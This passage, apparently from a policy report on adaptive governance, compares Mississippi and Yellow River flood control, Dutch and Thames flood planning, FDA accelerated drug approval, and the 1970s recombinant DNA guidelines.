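The commission approved closing more natural outlets, including Cypress Creek in Arkansas in about 1920. In 1922 a flood set record heights below the mouth of the White River, although it carried considerably less water than the floods of 1912 and 1916. This was strong evidence that confining the river was making floods higher. Some people asked for a national laboratory to test alternatives, but the commission helped defeat the bill to create one. In its annual report for 1926, the commission announced that the levees were "in condition to prevent the destructive effects of floods".

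### The 1927 flood and the floodways

In the spring of 1927 the levees broke in about 145 places. Water covered some 27,000 square miles and drove more than 600,000 people from their homes. Officials counted about 250 deaths, and historians think the real number was higher.

The Flood Control Act of 1928 kept the levees and added floodways, land reserved for water that the main channel cannot hold. Before 1927, engineers built levees to withstand the last great flood (Camillo 2012, *Divine Providence*). Afterwards they planned for a "project design flood", the largest they thought probable. Government forecasters studied 35 hypothetical combinations of real storms to work out the current version. This method is close to the scenario planning that Rowell and Wiener recommend for extreme risks.

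The army engineers also got their laboratory, which opened at Vicksburg, Mississippi, in 1929. Because of its studies, the commission agreed to shorten the river by cutting through its bends, a method it had opposed in 1880. When a huge flood came in 1937, the cuts lowered the water level by as much as five feet. In the economic models, this would count as learning by waiting, because the engineers could test ideas without another disaster.

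One planned floodway would have carried water through farmland in Arkansas and Louisiana. People there fought it until Congress abandoned the plan in 1941 in favour of higher levees.

The system faced its hardest test in 2011, when the river set records for peak discharge from Cairo, Illinois, to Baton Rouge, Louisiana. The commission's president ordered three floodways into use. Engineers blew up a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, on the night of May 2, and the water covered about 130,000 acres of farmland. They then opened the Bonnet Carré spillway, which empties into a lake near New Orleans, and the Morganza floodway, which leads into the Atchafalaya basin. George Grugett, an executive of the valley's flood control association, wrote in the foreword to Camillo's book that nobody died and that the only land that flooded was land that was supposed to. His association had lobbied for the system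 since the 1920s and had an interest in praising it, but the contrast with the 1927 flood is still large.

The floodways sent water onto land where people farmed and lived. At Birds Point the government had bought the right to flood most of the land decades earlier, but Missouri still went to court to stop the flooding. The flood destroyed Pinhook, a village that Black farmers had founded there in the 1940s, when few landowners elsewhere would sell to them. Floodways reduce the total damage by concentrating it on fewer people, so somebody has to decide who those people are and what they get in return. The people in the path of the abandoned floodway had enough political power to block it. In 2011 the river reached record heights from Vicksburg to Red River Landing in Louisiana, downstream of where that floodway would have begun.

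### When narrow dykes work

China debated scour three centuries before Eads. The Yellow River carries far more silt than the Mississippi, and the silt settles wherever the current slows. As the bed rises, people raise the dykes to match, and in places the river flows above the surrounding plain. Much earlier, around 6 BCE, Jia Rang, an adviser to the Han court, proposed moving people to give the river room to spread. He ranked endless repair of the old dykes as the worst option.

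Pan Jixun, who directed the river works four times under the Ming dynasty in the sixteenth century, took the opposite view. He argued that dividing the river slowed it, so every branch filled with silt. His engineers closed the side branches and confined the water between narrow dykes so that the current would carry the silt out to sea. The Yellow River broadly kept the course he fixed in the 1570s until 1855, although it broke its dykes many times.

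Pan's success was partial. The riverbed kept rising, and in the 1590s floodwater backed up towards the tombs of the emperor's ancestors. The court removed Pan, and his successors cut new channels to let water out. Besides the narrow dykes, Pan had also built a second line of dykes farther back and overflow weirs to release the largest floods.

Confinement can therefore work on rivers where the faster water removes silt more quickly than the river brings it. Camillo and Pearcy note that silt makes up at most 0.26 percent of the Mississippi's weight in flood, whereas the Missouri's share can exceed 2 percent and the Yellow River's is far higher still. They add that lessons from other rivers often do not apply to the Mississippi. Eads mistakenly assumed that a method that had worked at the river's mouth would work for a thousand miles upstream, and the commission kept making the same assumption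 after gauge readings suggested it was wrong.

### The levee effect

Even a levee that holds can increase the damage from later floods. Gilbert White, an American geographer, argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood losses depend largely on where people choose to build. A levee stops the small floods that used to remind people of the danger, so they build more houses and factories behind it. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

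Suppose a river floods a town once in ten years on average and destroys property worth 10 each time, an average loss of 1 a year. A levee reduces the frequency to once in a hundred years. If the town then grows until it has property worth 100 at risk, the average loss is back to 1 a year, and a flood that comes over the levee does ten times as much damage as before. But the town has had the use of the land in the meantime, so the levee may still have been worth building. White complained that governments relied on levees and neglected other measures, such as restrictions on building.

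This effect makes it harder to say how much levees save. Camillo reports that the Mississippi project has cost about $14 billion and prevented more than $478 billion in damage. The second figure probably includes damage to buildings that nobody would have put on an unprotected flood plain. According to ENR's *Construction History*, levees have shrunk the river's flood plain by 90 percent, and about four million people live in the area the project covers.

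London shows how hard the effect is to measure. Between 2009 and about 2020, the number of homes in the area covered by its flood plan rose by 17 percent and the population by 14 percent. But London as a whole grew almost as fast, so the defences may have had little to do with it. The evidence about awareness is more direct. Ramsbottom and Reeder, two of the plan's developers, reported in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) that few people along the estuary thought about flooding, because the defences were so good that people had little need to.

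The levee effect resembles the Collingridge dilemma, since the more people build behind a levee, the more it costs to change the policy.

### Room for the River

In 1995, high water on the Rhine and Meuse forced about 250,000 people in the Netherlands to leave their homes. The Dutch had relied on dykes for centuries, but raising them again would have made flooding deeper if one broke. The government instead budgeted about €2.3 billion for a programme to give the rivers more space.

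Dutch Water Sector's *Room for the River Programme* lists more than 30 projects, in which engineers lowered flood plains, moved dykes back, deepened side channels and dug bypasses. The branches of the Rhine were supposed to be able to carry 16,000 cubic metres of water a second without flooding by 2015, but the work ran late. Engineers had finished most of it by the end of 2018.

At Nijmegen, where the river Waal narrows at a bend, engineers moved the dyke inland and dug a second channel, which turned part of the old bank into an island. The project lowered the calculated water level in an extreme flood by about 35 centimetres, against a target of 27, according to OiEau's *Room for the River*. In 2022 the city decided to keep most of the island as a park and not build housing there, which avoids exposing more homes to floods.

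Utrecht University's *Room for the River* attributes much of the programme's progress to how it was organised. Local authorities helped design the projects, which increased public support and prevented lawsuits, and a national office checked whether each project met its goals on time and within budget. Money was still short, and Climate-ADAPT, a European information service, reports that provinces had to contribute more.

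No flood on record has brought 16,000 cubic metres a second down the Rhine, so the evidence that the programme works comes mostly from calculation. The target is also provisional. The government plans the country's flood defences through its Delta Programme, whose planners assume that the maximum could reach 18,000 in the longer term and review their regional strategies periodically.

### Adaptation pathways

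Dutch researchers have turned this kind of planning into a general method, which Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues described in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners agree on a long-term goal, commit only to the first steps, and set up a framework for choosing the later ones.

The method treats every measure as temporary. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, a point planners call its adaptation tipping point. They then work out which measures could take over. The result looks like a metro map, where each line is a measure that ends at its tipping point and the stations are places to change to another measure. Planners can use the map to avoid early steps that would rule out useful measures later. This applies Arrow and Fisher's option value to a sequence of decisions.

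The map shows the sea level at which to change lines, not the date. If sea level rises twice as fast as expected, the tipping point stays at half a metre but arrives in half the time. Planners therefore need to monitor sea level and decide on the next measure well before the current line ends, because building it takes time.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan, which the Environment Agency first published in 2012, uses the pathways approach. Its central structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in the east of the city. Ramsbottom and Reeder explain how the planners decide when to act:

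1. They list the causes of changing flood risk, such as climate change and ageing walls.
2. For each cause they choose an indicator that they can measure, such as sea level.
3. They set a threshold, the value of the indicator at which the present defences will no longer be good enough.
4. They identify works that would deal with the problem, such as higher walls.
5. They estimate the lead time, meaning how long those works would take to plan and build.
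6. They forecast when the indicator will reach the threshold, and count back from that date to find when somebody must decide.

In symbols,

$$t_{\text{decision}} = t_{\text{threshold}} - L - m,$$

where $L$ is the lead time and $m$ is a margin for uncertainty in the forecast. The trigger is therefore a forecast. A fisheries agency can cut its quota after the stock has fallen, but a city that waits until its walls are too low will spend years unprotected while it builds higher ones.

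One indicator is how often the Barrier closes. Walls upstream of it hold back ordinary high tides, and operators close the gates when a tide might come over those walls. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, so the planners set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, down from 70 in a 2008 draft. As the sea rises, more tides could come over the walls, so the planners intend to raise them so that the gates can stay open more often.

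Officials check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), which presents the first full review, reports that sea level at the mouth of the estuary rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, roughly as the plan had assumed. Thames Barrier closures ranged from five or fewer in most years to 50 in 2013–14, with no statistically significant increase.

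The planners nonetheless moved two of the plan's main dates, as Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records:

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
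| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |

The planners moved the upstream date because they had a better forecast. A UK government case study describes a new computer model that simulated many possible futures for the Barrier, including tidal cycles and storm surges as well as sea-level rise. The model showed that closures could approach the limit sooner than the planners had thought. They brought the work forward by 15 years, although the closure record did not yet show a clear trend.

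The plan is also quite precautionary. Because so much is at stake in London, the planners used the highest official scenario for sea-level rise, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, instead of a middle estimate. If the sea rises more slowly, they can delay the later works.

Even so, the revision may have come too late. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. The plan's decision date of 2040 allows that much time before 2070, but replacing the Barrier between 2050 and 2060 could require a decision between 2020 and 2030. The earlier of those dates passed before the ten-year review was finished. The agency replied that it was assessing options for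 upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

Money and legal power are further problems. A new barrier would reportedly cost at least £20 billion, more than the £16.2 billion that the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives for the entire plan to 2100. The agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's 3,000 or so fixed defences. An 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall in London and charge the owner, but it has no such express power farther out. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports that some officials doubt they can raise the upstream defences because so many landowners would have to take part. London has the monitoring and triggers that adaptive governance requires, but the agency cannot act on them alone.

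### Walls, channels and time

The slogan's choice between a channel and a wall does not match how these rivers are managed. The Mississippi has levees to protect the places where people live, and floodways because the levees cannot hold every flood. The Dutch moved the dyke at Nijmegen rather than removing it. London relies almost entirely on walls and gates, yet its plan comes closest to the definition of adaptive governance, because officials have said in advance what would make them change it.

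Floodways also have to be built before the flood. In April 1927, with no floodway near New Orleans, officials dynamited the levee at Caernarvon, downstream of the city, to lower the river. This flooded the homes of about 10,000 people, most of whom received little or no compensation. Levee breaks already happening upstream would probably have spared the city anyway. Army engineers finished the Bonnet Carré spillway above New Orleans in 1931, so during the 2011 flood its operators only had to open it.

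## Medicines: approval before sale and early approval with later checks

A company can test a new drug on a few thousand people before everyone else can buy it, but river engineers cannot test a levee this way. Most governments now require these drug trials. The United States made its requirement much stricter in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, which it had largely escaped.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

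Thalidomide was a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal sold over the counter, supposedly without side effects. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that an American licensee applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 for permission to sell it. At the time, a company could legally start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the newly hired medical officer who reviewed the application, kept objecting that the safety data were incomplete.

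In 1961 doctors abroad began to connect thalidomide with babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew its application. The FDA estimates that the drug deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The United States had about 17 cases, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, because some mothers got thalidomide overseas and some American doctors had handed out samples of the unapproved drug.

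Kelsey could not have known in 1960 what thalidomide did to unborn children. Her delay was so valuable because people in other countries were taking the drug in the meantime, which revealed the harm. Gans describes the same advantage of letting others go first with AI.

The news revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had promoted with little success. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 ended approval by default, as Clarke explains in *50 Years*. The FDA now had 180 days to evaluate an application, and the company could not sell the drug until the agency approved it. Companies also had to report adverse events and prove in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked.

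Requiring proof of efficacy was the most expensive of these changes. But thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the FDA could already refuse a drug on safety grounds, as Global Health NOW points out. The case for the efficacy requirement therefore has to rest on other drugs.

### What the wait cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the amendments cost. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before. According to a table in Stanford University lecture notes, he found that companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

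Peltzman used sales of new drugs to estimate how much patients gained from them, and thus what the missing drugs would have been worth. He also used the sales data to test whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If doctors had been prescribing many useless drugs before 1962, they should have stopped as they learned the drugs didn't work, and this pattern should have become less common after the law took effect. Peltzman found no such improvement. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, reports a net cost of $300–400 million a year from illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

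Other researchers compared countries, and in the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the term "drug lag" for the delay between a drug's arrival in Britain and its arrival in the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, says the estimated cost of developing a drug rose at least tenfold between the early 1960s and 1976.

Critics questioned both the count and the valuation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) criticized Peltzman's paper in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment in the same journal. A comparison of the years before and after 1962 cannot separate the law's effect from other causes. Companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more cautious under any law. Economists who used Britain as a control found that research productivity fell there too,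 but less steeply than in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused only part of the American decline.

Simple counts also give a breakthrough and a minor variation the same weight. And a lag can protect people. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors prescribed from 1970 and the FDA never approved, damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it.

Peltzman's valuation is the weaker half of his analysis because it assumes that doctors and patients can find out for themselves whether a drug works. The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether drugs already on sale worked. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades. The lag was probably real and led to deaths, but Peltzman's figure leaves out much of what patients gained from evidence about whether drugs worked.

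### Why regulators fear one error more

The victims of a bad approval are easier to see than those of a delayed cure, and officials are praised and criticised accordingly. President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award open to an American civil servant, as FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* records, but no comparable honour exists for approving a good drug early. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a drug, though it had held too many hearings criticising approvals to count.

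Officials who expect more blame for a missed harm than for a false alarm restrict too often, even if they read the evidence correctly. In Kaivanto's terms, they act as if $R$, the seriousness of a false alarm relative to a missed harm, were lower than it is for society.

AIDS changed this because patients knew they were dying for lack of a drug, and they organised. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental treatments.

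### Accelerated approval

The FDA's answer was a rule of December 1992 that created accelerated approval. It works in four steps:

1. A company develops a drug for a serious disease that existing treatments do not handle well.
2. It shows that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For a cancer drug this might be tumour shrinkage instead of longer life. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
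3. The FDA approves the drug for sale, and the company agrees to a timetable for a confirmatory trial.
4. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If the trial fails or the company does not pursue it properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

This is the adaptive loop with a monitor, a trigger and a responsible body, but it differs from the small trial in the worked example in two ways. First, nothing limits how many patients may take the drug before it is known to work. Second, selling the drug reveals little about whether it works, because cancer patients live or die for many reasons and doctors need a comparison group to isolate the drug's effect. Early sale gives patients earlier access, but almost all the evidence comes from the confirmatory trial.

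Selling a drug before its trial is finished can slow the trial down. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them something else, and a company already earning money from the drug has less reason to finish the trial quickly.

The European Medicines Agency tested a gradual form of early approval in its adaptive pathways pilot from 2014 to 2016. Companies planned to launch a drug for a small group of patients with great need, then widen its use as evidence arrived, partly from ordinary medical practice. They submitted 62 proposals. Critics objected that records from ordinary practice are a poor substitute for randomised trials, and the agency found many of the companies' plans for collecting such records vague. It added the idea to its existing advice to companies and created no new kind of approval. Europe already had a conditional authorisation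 for drugs with incomplete evidence, which lapses after one year unless renewed. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so the drug stays on sale until someone acts to withdraw it.

### The record

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) followed all 278 accelerated approvals from the programme's first three decades.

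| Approved in | Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved at end of 2021 | Median years to confirmation | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Total | 278 | 139 | 32 | 107 | 3.2 | not given |

Beakes-Read and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Amgen, call the programme largely successful and describe the faster withdrawals of the last decade as a significant improvement. Some of that improvement is illusory because the last row can include only cases that ended quickly. A drug approved in 2018, for example, could not have spent ten years on the market by 2021.

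The first two decades are a fairer test because nearly all of the approvals from that period have been resolved. Of those 111 approvals, companies confirmed the drug's benefit for 79 percent, and 16 percent were withdrawn. The FDA's early decisions were therefore mostly right by its own standard, but the drugs that failed typically stayed on sale for about a decade.

A drug can be "confirmed" without anyone learning whether patients live longer, because the confirmatory trial may again use a surrogate endpoint as its main measure. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017 and found that this was true of every required confirmatory trial for 23 of them.

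In 2022, 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of these had missed an original completion date, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Four trials were between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

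A failed trial did not guarantee withdrawal either. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight uses with a failed confirmatory trial among non-cancer drugs approved up to 2018. The FDA converted three of them to regular approval after other trials succeeded. Only one had been withdrawn because of the failure, and that took more than eleven years.

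The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the maker refused to withdraw it and asked for a hearing, which the FDA did not hold until October 2022. Outside advisers then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA removed it in April 2023, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

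### Aducanumab

The most controversial use of the programme was for aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen ran two identical trials to test whether it also slowed mental decline, and stopped both in 2019 when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The final data showed a benefit in one trial and none in the other.

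Biogen and the FDA worked together to explain the difference. The HHS inspector general found records of 13 meetings with the company in total in the FDA's drug files, but a congressional investigation counted at least 40 in a single year. The FDA then asked eleven outside advisers whether the successful trial was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, but switched to accelerated approval, on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It had never asked the advisers whether this was so. Neither trial had been designed to test it, and the agency's own statistical reviewer objected. Senior officials replied that patients had an urgent need and that a confirmatory trial would settle the question. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

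Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Adieu, Aduhelm*. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in certain clinical trials, and few people took the drug. Medicare had therefore done the approval system's job of keeping an unproven drug out of wide use. Biogen dropped Aduhelm in January 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial, so whether the drug worked was never established. Managed Healthcare Executive's *One third of accelerated approvals have delayed confirmatory trials* had listed the trial for completion in October 2026.

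Amyloid removal was a plausible surrogate. Biogen and its partner Eisai had a second drug, lecanemab, that also removed amyloid. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on January 6, 2023, and full approval on July 6 because a confirmatory trial had verified a benefit, according to AJMC's *Biogen Abandons Aducanumab, Pivots Focus to Lecanemab for Alzheimer Disease* (2024). Patients and doctors faced six months of uncertainty over lecanemab, compared with more than two and a half years over aducanumab.

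An approval based on weak evidence can also lower the standard for later ones. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, against the advice of its own review team. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but had still not produced evidence of a benefit when the HHS inspector general reported in January 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate endpoint. A reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

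### The 2022 reform and the programme in 2026

In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure and a council to make decisions more consistent. Companies must now report on their trials every six months, according to HCPLive.

Some evidence supports starting confirmatory trials early. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) studied 167 cancer uses, 31 of which had been withdrawn by August 2024. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval and 7.3 years if it had not. The numbers are small and the ranges overlap, but the difference is in the expected direction.

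The FDA applied the new standard in March 2024, when it refused Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of problems with enrolment in its confirmatory trials, as BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* reports. Draft guidance from January 2025 says enrolment will generally need to have started, but Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* notes that it sets no minimum number of patients.

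The system worked at a reasonable speed in a 2026 case. The FDA had approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for a form of lung cancer that had returned or grown after chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumours. In the confirmatory trial, patients who took it alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. The maker announced this in June 2026 and agreed to give up the approval, which the FDA withdrew on September 30 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Removing Makena after its failed trial had taken more than three years. Zepzelca's maker cooperated, however, so the case does not show how fast the FDA can withdraw an approval when the company resists.

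In the same month, Merck and Daiichi dropped plans to seek accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their early data were insufficient (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*).

Follow-up is weaker outside the programme. In 2021 the FDA gave ordinary approval to Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 patients by the autumn of 2025, and that the FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Hilzenrath also found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. RAPS's *Study* reports a more favourable result, that companies completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine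 in ten drugs that had them. The two findings are compatible because companies can complete studies years late.

These later checks matter more as drugs are approved on less evidence. In 2024, the FDA approved more than two-thirds of new drugs based on a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). The agency also has to supervise the checks while more than 1,000 of its jobs are unfilled, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

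### How long a failed drug can stay

A simple calculation shows how much depends on enforcement. Let $p$ be the probability that a drug works, $b$ its yearly benefit if it does, and $c$ its yearly cost if it doesn't, including side effects and the better treatments that patients forgo. Early approval brings the drug to patients $T$ years sooner. If the drug fails, it stays on sale for a further $D$ years before the regulator removes it. Compared with waiting for the full trial, early approval is worth

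$$T\,[pb-(1-p)c]-D(1-p)c.$$

Suppose $b = c$ and $T = 3$. Among the cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues could classify as converted or withdrawn, 77 percent were converted. With $p = 0.77$, early approval is worthwhile as long as failed drugs leave the market within about seven years. With $p = 0.6$, the limit is a year and a half. Slow removal is therefore acceptable only if the regulator's early evidence is good. Aducanumab and eteplirsen had neither good early evidence nor a prompt test. If failed drugs never leave the market, the losses eventually exceed any gain from early access, however often the regulator guesses right.

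## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium followed by rules that were relaxed

The 1962 drug law followed a disaster, but molecular biologists stopped some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 when nobody had seen one do any harm. The US government issued strict rules for this research in 1976 and had dropped most of them by 1982. This is one of the best-known cases of adaptive governance that began with strict rules.

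### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes a typical experiment. A scientist removes a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from a bacterium and cuts it open with an enzyme. The scientist also cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a human, and mixes the two. Some plasmids close up with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The scientist puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA along with their own each time they divide.

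The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and later to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned him to object that a gut bacterium was a dangerous place for genes from a tumour virus. Berg put off that step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson had to write the rules that followed as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

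SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines. By 1973, the several million people who had received those vaccines showed no sign of higher cancer rates, but nobody had studied these recipients thoroughly.

The technique then became much easier. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so pieces from any two organisms would join. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and his colleagues had combined two plasmids, each making bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

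### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 Berg's committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and proposed an international conference early in 1975, so scientists knew when they would next discuss the pause. The pause had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed.

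About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Few knew much about infectious disease. When a panel proposed detailed restrictions, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. The panel members admitted they had too little experience.

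Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This gave the participants a way to resume work without relying only on sealed rooms. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries, and Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed Berg's letter.

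The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the research resume with safeguards. These would be strictest at the start, and scientists would adjust them as their methods improved and their estimates of the risks changed.

### How the guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference. NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, and they took effect that day for its own laboratories and everyone it funded (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

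The guidelines gave each permitted experiment a level of physical containment:

- P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets for some operations.
- P3 kept air flowing into the laboratory so that organisms would not drift out.
- P4 confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

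Most experiments also required one of three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the gut, with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the system further, for example by making the bacteria depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, so that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign gene outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm that this limit was met.

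Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the combinations. These are some of the requirements for putting random fragments of an organism's DNA into K-12:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
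| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

Scientists could drop one containment level if they first purified the DNA to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes. This gave them a reason to learn more about the DNA they were handling.

Bacteria multiply, so using only a few does not make an experiment safe, as with the engineered pathogen in the worked example. Weakening them helps more, but some can still survive. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so if a strain just met the EK2 standard, spilling that much could leave about ten survivors carrying the foreign gene. This is why the guidelines required both physical and biological containment.

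Some experiments were off limits at any level. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, copy genes for powerful toxins, make plant diseases worse, or spread drug resistance that might undermine treatment. They also could not release any recombinant organism into the environment, a ban that would have covered field trials of genetically modified crops. Cultures larger than 10 litres needed special permission if the DNA was known to make harmful products.

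Each lead scientist had to estimate the hazard and propose safeguards. The university's biohazard committee certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the scientist's judgment when they considered the grant. The advisory committee handled disputes and assessed new host bacteria. It could recommend changes to the rules, but the NIH director decided whether to adopt them.

### Slow revision, then fast

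The guidelines called for a review at least once a year but set out no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson, the director, concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months but were "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Environmental law required a long study of their effects, opponents went to court, and officials held repeated hearings on the new draft.

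Much of the evidence was available early in this period. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Specialists in infection already knew some of this. Fredrickson regretted that the scientists who drafted the rules had not consulted these specialists, who could have told them how unlikely a K-12 epidemic was. NIH did not issue the revised guidelines until December 1978.

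The revision lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those with the least potential hazard. It also created a procedure through which anyone could propose further changes. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the advisory committee debated it in public and voted, and an official made the final decision. Under this procedure, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of Europe's part in the debate, notes that the 1978 guidelines also suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions, the reverse of the Wingspread rule.

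Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the main changes that followed:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many scientists had to notify only their local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other hosts and less paperwork |
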